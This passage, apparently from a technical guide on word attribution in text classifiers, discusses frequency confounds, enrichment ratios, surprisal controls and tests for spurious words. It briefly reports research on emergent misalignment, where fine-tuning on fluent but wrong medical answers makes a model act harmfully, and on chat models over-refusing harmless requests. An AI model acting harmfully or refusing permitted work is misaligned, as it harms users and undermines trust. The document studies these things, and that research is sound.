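In the two Llama models, the sink stays at the first position and also follows the marker. In Mistral, it mostly follows the marker, and the share at the first position was only 3% without BOS. Kiya and colleagues measured attention, but an analyst can do the same with attribution scores, provided the predictions are also recorded. A token's distance from the start of the text can matter too. In *Attention Needs to Focus* (2026), models pretrained with a fixed [Mask] token near the start of every text used it as the sink, but when the token was about 16 positions in, the first token became the sink again.

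With BERT, the analyst can replace the [SEP] between two sentences with a full stop. If the prediction changes, the separator matters. If it stays the same, the separator may still matter, because the segment embeddings also mark where the second sentence begins. The analyst can test for this redundancy by changing the separator and the segment embeddings together.

*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* reports a lower score for "Sentence" in GPT-Neo, which splits the word, than in models that keep it whole. That comparison changes both the model and the tokenisation. A cleaner test gives one model the same text twice, with the word first as its usual single token and then as pieces that spell it. If the word's combined score changes but the prediction barely does, the aggregation rule or the attribution method is probably responsible for the change in score. If the prediction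 changes a lot, the model isn't treating the pieces as the same word, so the two scores aren't comparable.

A report should give the special tokens' share of the attribution mass, the word ranking with those tokens held fixed, and the ranking after deleting their scores. If the two rankings agree, the treatment of special tokens has little effect on the conclusion about words. If they differ, the analyst should compare them by ablating the disputed words while leaving the special tokens in place.

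## Comparing attribution mass with token frequency

If [SEP] receives 30% of the attribution mass in a corpus, part of that share may come from how often [SEP] occurs. Comparing a token's share of the mass with its share of the occurrences is the easiest of the checks because it needs no retraining or altered texts. It can show that scores vary with token frequency, but finding out why is harder because frequency affects the classifier, the attribution method and the averages.

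### The enrichment ratio

The procedure has five steps. A token type here means all occurrences of the same token.

1. Score every text in a held-out set, keeping the output, baseline and reduction fixed.
2. For each token type w, count the occurrences $n_w$ and add up the absolute scores.
3. Divide the type's share of the mass by its share of the N tokens in the set:

$$E_w = \frac{\sum_{i \in w} |s_i| \,\big/\, \sum_{j} |s_j|}{n_w / N}$$

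4. Plot log $E_w$ against log $n_w$, with one point per type.
5. Read the texts behind the outliers.

A ratio of 1 means that a type gets exactly its proportional share. Suppose the set contains 1,000 film reviews of 20 tokens each, or 20,000 tokens in total:

| Token | Occurrences | Share of occurrences | Share of mass | Enrichment ratio | Ratio without special tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
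| [CLS] | 1,000 | 5% | 10% | 2 | – |
| [SEP] | 1,000 | 5% | 30% | 6 | – |
| the | 1,000 | 5% | 4% | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| spielberg | 20 | 0.1% | 2% | 20 | 30 |

For the last column, the analyst drops [CLS] and [SEP] and renormalises. The remaining tokens hold 60% of the mass and 90% of the occurrences, so every ratio rises by a factor of 0.9/0.6, or 1.5. The mass share of "the" goes from slightly below its share of occurrences to slightly above it, although none of its scores changed. Both figures are correct, but the first compares "the" with the average token and the second compares it with the average ordinary token. Saying that "the" gets too much or too little credit is therefore meaningless unless the analyst states which tokens are in the total.

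The example pools raw scores. Dividing each review's scores by their total first, as suggested earlier, makes the result depend on review length. Suppose half the reviews have 10 tokens and half have 30, and every token within a review gets the same score. [CLS] then holds 10% of the mass in a short review and 3.3% in a long one, an average of 6.7%. But it makes up 5% of all tokens, so its ratio of mass to frequency is 1.33 even though it scored the same as every other token in its review. Comparing [CLS] with an even split inside each review, instead of with its share of the corpus, corrects this.

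### Total mass and mean score

The enrichment ratio is the same thing as a type's mean absolute score divided by the mean for all tokens. Total mass is that mean multiplied by the number of occurrences. If the average absolute score in the example is 0.1, the two measures give different rankings:

| Token | Total absolute score | Mean absolute score |
|---|---|---|
| [SEP] | 600 | 0.60 |
| [CLS] | 200 | 0.20 |
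| the | 80 | 0.08 |
| spielberg | 40 | 2.00 |

"Spielberg" ranks last by total attribution and first by mean. The total shows where most of the attribution goes. The mean is better for finding shortcuts, because a name that occurs in 20 reviews can't account for much of the total, however strongly the classifier reacts to it.

A word's total attribution mass almost always rises with its frequency because it's a sum over occurrences. Counts of human highlights rise with frequency for the same reason. In *Modeling Subjective Assessments of Guilt in Newspaper Crime Narratives* (Kreiss, Wang and Potts, 2020), readers rated how likely a suspect was to be guilty and highlighted the text that had influenced them. The number of times they highlighted a word correlated at 0.97 with how often it occurred. Kreiss and colleagues therefore also measured the proportion of each word's occurrences that readers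 highlighted, which would be 14.88% by chance. On that measure, forms of "allege" still stood out, while words such as "newsletter" and "map" fell below chance.

Charts of individual scores need the same correction. Belew (2025), in *Attribution analysis of legal language as used by LLM*, ran integrated gradients on four BERT models for legal tasks and plotted how many occurrences of each frequent token fell into each narrow band of scores. Most scores were close to zero, but they leaned negative, most clearly for "the" and "a". However, "the" occurred 603,826 times in one of the datasets, almost nine times as often as "court", so its curve would reach further into the tails even if the two words had identical distributions. The scores for whole examples in that dataset averaged below zero for all four models, so the negative lean may have little to do with articles. Dividing each token's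 curve by its number of occurrences would correct for the difference in frequency.

### Four kinds of frequency

"Frequency" can refer to at least four different counts, and a link with attribution means something different for each.

| Count | What a link with attribution may reflect |
|---|---|
| In the scored texts | Arithmetic: totals grow with the count, and averages get noisier as it falls |
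| In the pretraining corpus | The length and position of the word's embedding |
| In the fine-tuning data | How much the classifier could learn about the word |
| Within each class | A cue to the label |

The counts can differ a lot for the same word. "Parliament" is common on Wikipedia and rare in film reviews, while "unfunny" is the reverse. These differences let an analyst separate the causes. If words that are rare on Wikipedia get higher scores than other words with the same fine-tuning count, the embeddings are a plausible cause. If scores vary with the fine-tuning count among words that are equally common on Wikipedia, the cause is more likely to be something the classifier learned, or failed to learn, from the labelled data.

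Pretraining frequency can also affect the model's behaviour. Zhou, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (*Frequency-based Distortions in Contextualized Word Embeddings*, 2021) found that BERT represents common and rare words with different geometry. As a result, BERT has more trouble telling South American and African countries apart than North American and European ones. If a classifier treats two rarely mentioned countries as interchangeable, a faithful attribution should reflect that, so a link between attributions and pretraining frequency doesn't necessarily mean the attribution method is flawed.

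The fine-tuning count matters most when it's close to zero. If a word never appears in the fine-tuning data, its input embedding receives no gradient, so it stays roughly at its pretrained value while the rest of the network changes. The classifier may then respond to the word in ways that no labelled example tested.

As an example of class frequency, suppose "spielberg" occurs 180 times in the fine-tuning data, 160 of them in positive reviews. A high score may then faithfully reflect a pattern the classifier learned. Statistical tests of such word–label associations are part of the search for spurious words.

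### When rare words deserve high scores

A downward slope on the plot doesn't necessarily indicate an error, because rare words carry more information. A token with probability p has an information content of −log₂ p. At the frequencies in the example, "the" has 4.3 bits and "spielberg" has 10.

These bits measure how much information a token gives about the text, not about the label. A typing error, for example, is rare but usually unrelated to sentiment. Still, "unwatchable" can help separate positive from negative reviews, while "the" hardly can, because it occurs in most reviews of both kinds. A good classifier should respond strongly to "unwatchable" and weakly to "the", so a faithful attribution will give higher scores to many rare words.

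Part of speech also links attribution to token frequency. Dong, Guan and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Explainability in NLP*, found that nouns, adjectives and verbs made up a large share of the highest-scoring words in three datasets. Most of these words are individually much rarer than articles and prepositions.

Java, Shahid and Agarwal (2024), in *Towards Operationalizing Right to Data Protection*, try to derive a link between a word's frequency and its gradient during training. They argue that a word's information content falls as it becomes more common, so its gradient must approach zero. The derivation is weak because it assumes that gradient size is proportional to information content, which is what it needs to prove.

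They also trained a sentiment classifier, an older recurrent network, on a mixture of product reviews, restaurant reviews and tweets, and added up the gradient for each token's embedding over ten passes through the data. More frequent tokens had smaller totals. But these gradients were of the training loss and were collected while the weights were still changing. An attribution uses the gradient of one prediction with the weights fixed, so the result can't establish that rare words get higher attribution scores.

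### How frequency can distort the scores

Gradient times input multiplies a token's score by the length of its embedding, which varies with word frequency. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *On the Sentence Embeddings from Pre-trained Language Models*, measured BERT's word embeddings and ranked the words by frequency on Wikipedia. The average length was 0.95 for the 100 most common words, 1.04 for the next 400, 1.22 for those ranked from 500 to 5,000, and 1.45 for the rarest group. With the same gradient and the same angle, a word in the rarest group would score about 1.5 times as high as one in the most common group. Embedding length alone could therefore explain a modest enrichment ratio, but not a ratio of 20.

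Layer normalisation can shrink the gradients of longer embeddings. This tends to cancel the effect of embedding length on gradient times input, and it can give rare words lower scores under the plain gradient norm. The direction of the distortion depends on the method and on where the analyst takes the gradient.

Embedding length also carries some information, so correcting for it can remove something meaningful. *Norm of Word Embedding Encodes Information Gain* (2022) links a word's squared embedding length to how far the words around it differ from text in general. The relation between length and frequency can also bend, which a straight line through the plot would miss. In the paper's embeddings, trained on Wikipedia with word2vec's skip-gram, an older method, length fell again for words with fewer than 100 occurrences, which the paper attributes to too little training.

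The pattern also varies between models. In *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*, Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) tracked how far each token's embedding moved around its own average during later training. In two decoder families, Pythia and SmolLM2, rare tokens moved more, with a correlation of about −0.5 between distance and log frequency. In EuroBERT, an encoder like BERT, the correlation was about −0.2 for the smaller model and 0.1 for the larger. Bernas and colleagues suggest that EuroBERT's higher masking rate or its balanced mix of languages may explain the difference. An analyst can check the classifier being studied by plotting its embedding lengths against token frequency, which takes one pass over the vocabulary.

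Rare words get fewer training updates, so their embeddings may not have converged. *TIDE* (2026) compares a token that makes up about 8 in a billion training tokens with one that makes up 8 in a thousand. In batches of 16,384 tokens, the rare token appears in about one batch in 7,400 and the common one in practically every batch. *TIDE* puts the gap in accumulated gradient at five orders of magnitude, but the difference in how many batches contain each token accounts for slightly less than four.

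This seems to contradict Java and colleagues, who found smaller totals for common words, but the two totals are calculated differently. *TIDE* sums squared gradient lengths, so its total never decreases. Java and colleagues sum the gradients as vectors before taking the length, so a word can have a small total after many large updates if its gradients from positive and negative reviews point in opposite directions.

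A model can sometimes learn as much about a word from fewer updates. *Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training* (2025) reports that a rare word's embedding changes more per occurrence than a common word's, but most rare words still kept traces of their random starting values. A classifier's response to a rare word may partly reflect those traces. That would be a fault in the model, which an attribution could accurately reflect.

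Explaining the loss instead of a logit creates a separate problem. As with probabilities, the gradient then includes a factor that depends on the classifier's confidence, in this case $1 - p_1$, where $p_1$ is the probability of the correct label. If $p_1$ is 0.99 for one review and 0.6 for another, the factor is 0.01 for the first and 0.4 for the second. With the same logit gradients, every token in the second, harder review gets a score 40 times as large. If rare words tend to occur in hard reviews, they'll look important even when the predictions depended mainly on other words.

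Ranking words by mean attribution score can put rare words at both ends of the list, because averages over few occurrences are noisier. Suppose no word has any real effect and individual signed scores vary around zero with a standard deviation of 0.1. The standard error of a word's mean score is 0.1/√n, which is 0.05 for a word with 4 occurrences and 0.005 for one with 400. Among 1,000 words of each kind, the highest mean would by chance be about 0.16 in the rare group and 0.016 in the common group.

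Taking absolute values before averaging removes part of the problem. The expected mean is then the same for rare and common words, but it still varies more for rare words, so most of the extreme averages still belong to them. *Norm of Mean Contextualized Embeddings Determines their Variance* (2024), summarizing earlier work, notes that BERT's vectors for common words tend to vary more across contexts. The average for a common word like "fine", however precise, may therefore combine several quite different uses.

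### What studies have found

Dong and colleagues directly tested how attribution scores relate to token frequency. They fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT on film-review sentiment, news topics and SNLI, and computed SHAP scores for 1,000 test texts per dataset. For each part of speech, they compared the training-set frequency of the top-scoring 30% of words with that of all words.

High-scoring words often had a lower mean frequency, but the medians barely differed and the results varied across datasets and models. Dong and colleagues concluded that the relation was "not certain".

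A few very common words can raise the mean frequency far above the median. If 99 words occur 10 times each and one occurs 10,000 times, the median is 10 and the mean is about 110. Removing the common word cuts the mean to 10 and leaves the median unchanged. The lower means could therefore come from a few very common words that rarely score highly, with no trend among the others. Comparing words within a part of speech also removed the contrast between, say, nouns and articles, which may account for much of the overall link between attribution and frequency.

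The crime-news study suggests noise more than a trend. Kreiss and colleagues trained BERT to predict the guilt ratings and averaged integrated-gradients scores over 20 models with different training and test splits. The scores varied most for rare words, as noisy averages would. Averaging over 20 models doesn't fix this, because a rare word may still occur in only three articles.

Some of the spread may be real, however. If word effects truly differ with variance τ² and individual scores have a noise variance σ², the variance of the means across words with n occurrences is

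$$\text{Var}(\bar s_w) = \tau^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

Plotting this variance against n would separate the two parts. If the variance shrinks towards zero for common words, it was mostly noise. If it levels off above zero, the words really do get different scores.

The attributions also differed from what people had highlighted. Words that readers marked more often than chance tended to push the predicted rating up, but the size of a word's attribution correlated at only 0.07 with the share of its occurrences that readers highlighted. The model had never seen the highlights and may have relied on other words, so this difference doesn't count against the attributions.

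The evidence on other models is just as limited. Kobayashi and colleagues' correlations, described earlier, concern vectors inside pretrained BERT, not a classifier's attributions. An analyst therefore can't reliably predict the slope for a new classifier and has to measure it.

### Controls for frequency

**Minimum counts** remove the noisiest word types. Wu and Ong ranked words by mean score and required at least 5 occurrences, while Kreiss and colleagues left out words with fewer than 25 when they analysed the highlights. In the worked example, "spielberg" would pass the first threshold but not the second. A high threshold reduces the effect of chance but can also discard the rare shortcuts a developer is looking for. The analyst should list the words the threshold removed, especially if they include names.

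A minimum of 5 is fairly lenient, because the standard error at that count is still 45% of the standard deviation of individual scores. Wu and Ong's lowest-ranked words for the plain gradient included "michael" and the word pieces "ka" and "ni", so rare-looking tokens can rank at the bottom as well as the top.

**Confidence intervals** let us keep rare types in the comparison while showing how uncertain their estimates are. If the absolute scores for "spielberg" have a mean of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 1.5, a 95% interval for the mean runs from about 1.3 to 2.7. Its enrichment ratio then lies between about 13 and 27, if we treat the corpus average as fixed. The name is clearly enriched, but the interval is too wide to rely on the exact figure of 20.

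This calculation assumes that the 20 occurrences are independent. If 15 come from one long review, those 15 are closer to a single observation. Resampling whole reviews with replacement and recomputing the ratio each time gives an interval that better accounts for this dependence.

**Shuffling scores within an example** tests whether a ratio could arise from the texts a token occurs in alone. The analyst randomly reassigns the scores among the positions in each text, recomputes every ratio and repeats this perhaps 1,000 times. Each text keeps its length, its total score and its few large scores, so if the real ratio for "spielberg" lies far above the shuffled ones, hard texts and small counts can't explain it.

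Including [SEP] in the shuffle assigns its large scores to ordinary words, which raises the scores expected for those words by chance. "The" would then look depleted, with a ratio of 0.8, although it gets more than its share of attribution among ordinary words. An analyst asking about words should therefore shuffle scores among words only. Shuffling also can't detect distortions caused by a token's own properties, such as an embedding with a large norm.

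**Frequency strata** let us compare each token with others of similar frequency. Suppose words with 10 to 50 occurrences have an average ratio of 8. "Spielberg", with a ratio of 20, is then 2.5 times as enriched as its peers, which is still notable but much less than the original figure suggests. Wide bands don't fully remove the confound, because a word with 10 occurrences may differ systematically from one with 50, but narrow bands contain few words.

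**Residuals** avoid the bands by fitting a curve:

$$\log E_w = g(\log n_w) + \text{residual}_w$$

If the curve g predicts a ratio of 8 at 20 occurrences, the residual for "spielberg" is log(20/8), or 0.92. The fit can include several frequencies, along with part of speech and the number of word pieces. It should allow the curve to bend, and it should give common words more weight because their ratios are more precise.

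Stratifying by frequency or using residuals can correct too much. If rare words do provide more evidence about the label, subtracting the frequency trend removes part of what the classifier learned. The corrected score shows whether a word scores highly for its frequency, not how important it truly is, so the results should include both the original and corrected scores.

### A surprisal control in practice

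*TAME* (Masud and Parvez, 2026) provides an unusually detailed example of these controls, though it covers the training tokens of a language model rather than the input tokens of a classifier. Masud and Parvez examined emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on narrow, flawed data makes a model behave harmfully in unrelated situations. The data consisted of medical questions with fluent but wrong answers, and they wanted to know which answer tokens were responsible for the misalignment.

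Their score for a token is the increase in its log probability from the original model to the fine-tuned one:

$$s_i = \log p_{\text{tuned}}(y_i) - \log p_{\text{base}}(y_i)$$

where both probabilities depend on the question and the preceding answer tokens. They scored 409,330 tokens with a version of Llama that had 8 billion parameters. The top 5% held 32% of the positive mass.

Masud and Parvez then sorted the tokens into categories. Among the top 1% in Llama, words that express certainty, such as "completely", "perfectly" and "safe", accounted for 12.9% of the attribution mass but only 5.3% of the corpus, an enrichment ratio of 2.4. Medical vocabulary accounted for 0.44% of the mass and 2.9% of the corpus. The flawed advice seemed to affect the model more through its confident tone than through its medical content.

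Rarity could explain this result, since the scores had a rank correlation of 0.68 with surprisal under the original model. Surprisal, $r_i = -\log p_{\text{base}}(y_i)$, is a finer measure than frequency because it depends on context, so a common word can have high surprisal in an unusual context.

Part of the correlation follows from the definition of the score. Substituting $r_i$ gives

$$s_i = r_i + \log p_{\text{tuned}}(y_i) \leq r_i$$

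because the log of a probability can't exceed zero. If the original model already gave a token a probability of 0.9, its score can be at most 0.11. At a probability of 0.01, the limit is 4.6. Predictable tokens therefore can't reach the top of the ranking, whatever role they play. The input marginalisation that Pham and colleagues tested has a similar ceiling.

To control for rarity, Masud and Parvez divided the tokens into five equal groups by surprisal. Within each group q, they compared a category's share of the highest-scoring tokens with its share of all tokens:

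$$E(c,q) = \frac{P(c \mid \text{top } 1\%,\, q)}{P(c \mid q)}$$

They also standardised the scores within ten surprisal bands, and in a separate test subtracted each example's average score. These are the ratios for words of certainty:

| Scores | Lowest surprisal | Second | Third | Fourth | Highest surprisal | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, raw | 1.76 | 1.03 | 1.86 | 2.18 | 2.02 | 1.86 |
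| Llama, standardised | 1.76 | 1.07 | 1.88 | 2.33 | 1.99 | 1.88 |
| Llama, centred by example | 1.14 | 0.84 | 1.49 | 2.02 | 2.01 | 1.49 |
| Qwen, raw | 1.10 | 0.78 | 1.07 | 1.59 | 1.59 | 1.10 |

In Llama, the enrichment remained after controlling for token frequency. In Qwen, a second model family, the uncontrolled ratio was 2.6, higher than Llama's, which on its own would have looked like a replication. But the median within groups was only 1.10, and centring lowered it to 0.77. Masud and Parvez conclude that rarity largely explains the pattern in Qwen.

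However, the median hides differences between groups. Qwen's ratio was still 1.59 in the two groups with the highest surprisal. These groups arguably matter more than the others, because the ceiling on the scores allows large scores only where surprisal is high. But the highest group has no upper limit on surprisal, so certainty words in it could still be rarer than the tokens they are compared with. Narrower bands and confidence intervals for the ratios would help to settle both points.

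The ratio is also in doubt because it depends on the word lists, and a different list could change it even if the scores stayed the same. The list of certainty words includes "no", "not", "can" and "all", and a word that is also on the function word list counts only as a certainty word.

Masud and Parvez then fine-tuned a smaller Llama model while ignoring the training loss on the top-scoring 40% of tokens. The rate of misaligned answers fell from 8.6% to 0.4%, whereas ignoring a random 40% left it at 8.0%. This is good evidence that the selected tokens matter, but they were also more surprising than the random ones, so the result doesn't separate the effect of attribution from that of rarity. Masud and Parvez acknowledge this and leave a comparison with equally surprising tokens to future work.

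The procedure is easy to apply to a classifier. The analyst uses a language model to compute the surprisal of each input token, then compares names, punctuation or any other category within surprisal bands. Unlike the original scores, however, gradient and leave-one-out scores on a classifier have no built-in upper limit.

### Dividing scores by frequency

A more direct approach is to correct every score by the token's frequency. Pu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Evaluation for Oversensitivity in LLMs*, do this in a search for words that make chat models refuse harmless requests. They trained a small classifier to imitate each model's refusals, ran integrated gradients on it and adjusted the result:

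$$\text{AdjIG}_i = \text{IG}_i \cdot \frac{1}{\text{freq}(x_i)^{\beta}}$$

Here freq is the word's frequency in English and β is 1. The stated purpose is to downweight generic words and highlight content words that may trigger a refusal.

With β = 1, the adjustment is very large. Suppose "terrible" has a score of 0.5 and a frequency of 20 per million, while an obscure word has a score of 0.01 and a frequency of 0.1 per million. Their adjusted scores are 25,000 and 100,000, so the obscure word ranks four times higher even though its original score was one-fiftieth as large. A word missing from the frequency list has no defined adjusted score unless the analyst adds smoothing.

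The formula also assumes that scores per occurrence grow in proportion to frequency. The evidence above gives no reason to expect that. If rare words have longer embeddings, gradient times input would tend to give them higher scores, and dividing by frequency would make the distortion worse. A type's total mass does grow with its count, so it makes sense to divide the total by frequency, as the enrichment ratio does. Dividing the resulting mean score by frequency again would correct for the count twice.

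An analyst who wants such an adjustment could at least estimate β from the data. If the mean absolute score is roughly proportional to frequency to the power b, setting β = b removes the trend. For a slope of b = −0.1, this means multiplying scores by frequency to the power 0.1 rather than dividing them by frequency. The warning about overcorrection still applies.

The adjustment is easier to defend for Pu and colleagues' purpose. They use the top three tokens of each prompt as seeds for new prompts and then measure refusals on the chat models themselves, so a poor seed mostly wastes effort. The adjusted scores would be misleading as an explanation of a classifier's decision, because they no longer add up to the change in output. A list of stop words would remove "the" and "of" without altering anything else.

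### How readers judge highlighted words

Even accurate scores can give a biased impression when shown as highlights. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) showed people sentences with words shaded by score and asked them to rate, from 1 to 7, how important a given word had been to the model. In the first study, 50 people each rated words in 150 English reviews. The scores were random, so the shading was unrelated to the words.

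The shading had by far the strongest effect on the ratings, as it should, but word length mattered too. Ratings rose with length up to about eight letters and then declined. Schuff and colleagues attribute the rise to the larger coloured area behind a longer word. Length also affected ratings in a German study with random scores and in a third study with integrated-gradients scores.

Word frequency had a significant effect only in the third study. The first two studies used random scores, which had no link with frequency. The third used integrated-gradients scores, which may have one, making it harder to separate the effects of frequency and shading in the statistical model. One positive result in three is weak evidence of a direct bias. Word length can still produce an indirect bias, because rare words tend to be longer and so have a larger shaded area. For example, "spielberg" has three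 times the shaded area of "the" when both have the same shading.

Readers' own opinions also affected their ratings. In the first study, words with strong positive or negative sentiment got higher ratings than their shading justified. One participant gave a shaded full stop a low rating after wondering why it would be important. People checking whether a classifier relies on separators may therefore dismiss the scores that would show it.

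Replacing the shading with a bar chart removed the effect of word length, since all the bars are the same width. Most of the other biases remained, so a developer comparing "the" with "spielberg" is better off with a table of each word's mean score, interval and number of occurrences.

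## Telling spurious words from useful ones

Suppose "spielberg" still scores highly when an analyst compares it only with equally rare words. Whether the name is a spurious cue still depends on the data as well as the classifier. A word can be associated with a label, used by the classifier, both or neither, as these invented examples from film reviews show:

| Associated with a label | Used by the classifier | Example |
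|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | "excellent" is mostly in positive reviews and raises the score |
| Yes | No | "cinematography" is mostly in positive reviews, but the classifier relies on the adjectives around it |
| No | Yes | "not" is equally common in both classes, but it reverses the words after it |
| No | No | "Tuesday" is equally common in both classes and has no effect |

The first row covers both spurious and useful words. *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis* (Chew, Lin and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a classifier that learns from reviews praising "performances" and then labels "lackluster performances" as positive.

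The model's internal vectors may not separate spurious words from useful ones either. Chew and colleagues filtered Amazon reviews so that every review containing "movie" was negative, then fine-tuned RoBERTa on them. Before fine-tuning, the nearest neighbours of "movie" in the model's vector space included "film" and "music", but afterwards they included "flawed" and "disappointing". A faithful attribution would therefore give "movie" a score similar to the scores of those two words.

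### Measuring association in the data

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) compares how common a label y is among occurrences of a word w with how common it is overall:

$$\text{PMI}(w,y) = \log \frac{p(y \mid w)}{p(y)}$$

PMI ignores how often the word occurs, so a word that appears once gets the highest possible value for whatever label its text happens to have. Local mutual information (LMI) weights PMI by the share of all word occurrences that are w in a text labelled y:

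$$\text{LMI}(w,y) = p(w,y)\, \log \frac{p(y \mid w)}{p(y)}$$

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, use a z-test instead. If a word occurs n times and a share $\hat p$ of those occurrences has the label, then

$$z = \frac{\hat p - p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)/n}}$$

where $p_0$ is the share expected if the word carried no information, or 1/3 for three balanced classes. The three measures can rank words very differently. This example assumes three balanced classes and 100,000 word occurrences in total:

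| Word | Occurrences in one class | PMI | LMI (× 10⁻⁵) | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 3,600 of 10,000 | 0.08 | 277 | 5.7 |
| outdoors | 60 of 100 | 0.59 | 35 | 5.7 |
| juggling | 6 of 10 | 0.59 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| a typing error | 1 of 1 | 1.10 | 1.1 | 1.4 |

PMI ranks the typing error first, while LMI ranks "the" first. The z-test gives "the" and "outdoors" the same value, because a small excess over many occurrences can be as statistically significant as a large excess over a few.

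Gardner and colleagues tested all 28,000 words in SNLI at the 1% level with a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. That puts the threshold at about z = 5.0. "Outdoors" would exceed it and "juggling" would not, although each has 60% of its occurrences in one class. With three classes, a word with 12 or fewer occurrences can't exceed the threshold even if all of them have the same label, while a word with 10,000 occurrences needs only 35.7% in one class. Whether the test can detect a cue therefore depends on the word's frequency, and it can miss a rare shortcut. It would detect "spielberg" from the earlier example, since 160 of its 180 occurrences are positive, which gives z = 10.4 in a two-class task.

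The test also treats occurrences as independent. Gardner and colleagues count every appearance separately, so a word repeated within one text can look better supported than it is.

In SNLI, the words with the strongest statistical evidence of a link to a label included "for" and "to" for neutral, and "there" and "near" for entailment. To test whether such words influence a model, Gardner and colleagues fed single words to ALBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, fine-tuned on SNLI. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the highest z-values to the 50 with the lowest. The model's predicted probability for the label was higher with the first group than with the second, by 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. They acknowledge that one-word inputs are very unnatural, so the result may not reflect how the model treats these words in sentences.

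### Whether every single-word correlation is spurious

Besides proposing a test, Gardner and colleagues argue that in a language-understanding task, *every* correlation between a single word and a label is spurious. For example, "amazing" can appear in a sarcastic or negated sentence, so a competent reader wouldn't judge a review by that word alone. They call a task a competency problem if no single feature gives any information about the label.

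They also argue that realistic datasets will drift away from this ideal as they grow. In their model of biased data collection, an annotator discards a proportion r of the examples in which a word appears with the "wrong" label. For two classes, the share of the favoured label rises from ½ to

$$p(y \mid w) = \frac{1}{2 - r}$$

With r = 0.1, the share is 52.6%. Collecting more data in the same way doesn't change the share, but it makes the deviation easier to detect, and z would reach 5 at about 9,000 occurrences.

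Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, replies that some of these correlations are much worse than others. Suppose reviewers like pizza, so that both "pizza" and "amazing" in "the pizza was amazing" correlate with positive labels. We can easily imagine reviewers who dislike pizza, but not reviewers who use "amazing" as an insult. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" also usually leaves the label unchanged, whereas replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it. Eisenstein would target correlations like the one for "pizza", where the word helps predict the label but changing it doesn't change the true label.

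A toy grammar shows how easily harmless correlations arise. Each sentence has a topic, a linking phrase such as "is" or "isn't", and an adjective. Suppose 10% of positive reviews and 10% of negative ones use negation. Positive adjectives then appear in 90% of positive reviews ("is delicious") and 10% of negative ones ("isn't delicious"), even without biased data collection. For both the linking phrases and the adjectives to be uninformative, exactly half the reviews in each class would have to use negation. Changing either part would still reverse the label, so a z-value of zero doesn't show that a classifier should ignore a word.

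*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) adds that a feature can be spurious even when the true label depends on it. In natural language inference, for example, adding "not" to a hypothesis often changes the correct answer, so a classifier should respond to it, but it shouldn't predict contradiction from "not" alone. For such words, neither Gardner and colleagues' criterion nor Eisenstein's invariance holds.

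Part of this dispute is about goals. Gardner and colleagues accept that using "amazing" helps a system whose purpose is to classify film reviews accurately, but they object to treating it as evidence that a machine understands language. A developer debugging a classifier usually wants accurate classification, so Eisenstein's position is more useful. It requires the developer to state what shouldn't matter, such as which actors appear in a film, and statistics can't determine that. The z-test is still a good way to list candidate words.

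### Combining data statistics with attributions

Data statistics describe the texts and attributions describe the classifier, so several methods combine them.

In *Towards Interpreting and Mitigating Shortcut Learning Behavior of NLU Models* (2021), Du, Manjunatha and colleagues ranked words by LMI for each label and called the top 5% the "head", which consisted largely of function words, negations, punctuation and numbers. They then computed integrated gradients for BERT on MNLI, a natural language inference dataset with more varied texts than SNLI. The word with the highest integrated gradients score was in the head for 25.3% of texts. At least one of the top two words was in the head for 51.3%, and at least one of the top three for 66.0%. They concluded that the model relies too heavily on these words.

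The percentages are hard to interpret without knowing what share of the tokens are head words, and LMI ranks common words highly by design. If head words made up 30% of the tokens, picking one, two or three tokens at random would include at least one head word 30%, 51% and 66% of the time, which is very close to the MNLI results. Comparing words of similar frequency would show whether the scores favour label-linked words over other common ones.

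Du and colleagues also explained just the classification layers on top of BERT, so a high score at the word "only" may come from the words around it, as with the @mentions in tweets.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models*, compare attributions across datasets instead of using word–label counts. Their procedure has three steps:

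1. Average the attention that [CLS] pays to each word over a whole dataset, and subtract a penalty for rare words.
2. Run the same classifier on a second dataset for the same task, and keep words that rank highly only in the first. "Spielberg" may matter for film reviews but not for restaurants, while "great" should matter for both.
3. Replace each remaining word with synonyms and keep it if accuracy changes a lot. This step is meant to rescue useful words that belong to one domain, such as "delicious".

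Three crowd workers judged the top 50 words after each step. The table gives the share they confirmed as shortcuts:

| Dataset | After step 1 | After step 2 | After step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 2% | 4% | 32% |
| Yelp reviews | 18% | 30% | 56% |
| Amazon kitchen reviews | 78% | 100% | 100% |

The improvement is clear, but the workers only judged whether a word determined the sentiment of sample sentences. Their answers show that people find "utensils" irrelevant to sentiment, not that the classifier relies on it. Only the third step tests the classifier's behaviour, and its replacements can be awkward. In one kitchen review, changing "bread" to "loaf" turned a negative prediction positive, but it also produced the odd phrase "it would keep loaf I made fresh".

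The penalty in the first step is severe. For a word with c occurrences, the adjusted score is

$$\hat I = \log I - \frac{\lambda}{\log(1 + c)}$$

With λ = 8 and natural logarithms, a word that occurs once needs a raw score about 18,000 times as high as that of a word that occurs 100 times to rank equally. This penalty removes noise but may also remove rare names. Wang and colleagues say the method is not very sensitive to λ, yet the top-50 lists for λ = 4 and λ = 10 share only 56% of their words.

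The second step depends on the choice of datasets. It will keep a spurious cue as "useful" if both datasets share it, which is likely if they were annotated using the same instructions.

Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts*, trace a prediction back to words in the training data. For a given test text, their method first finds the training texts that most influenced the prediction. One way is to estimate how the prediction would change if a training text had more weight. The method then scores the tokens of each influential text by the gradient of its influence:

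$$\nabla_{x_i} I(z_t, x_i, y_i)$$

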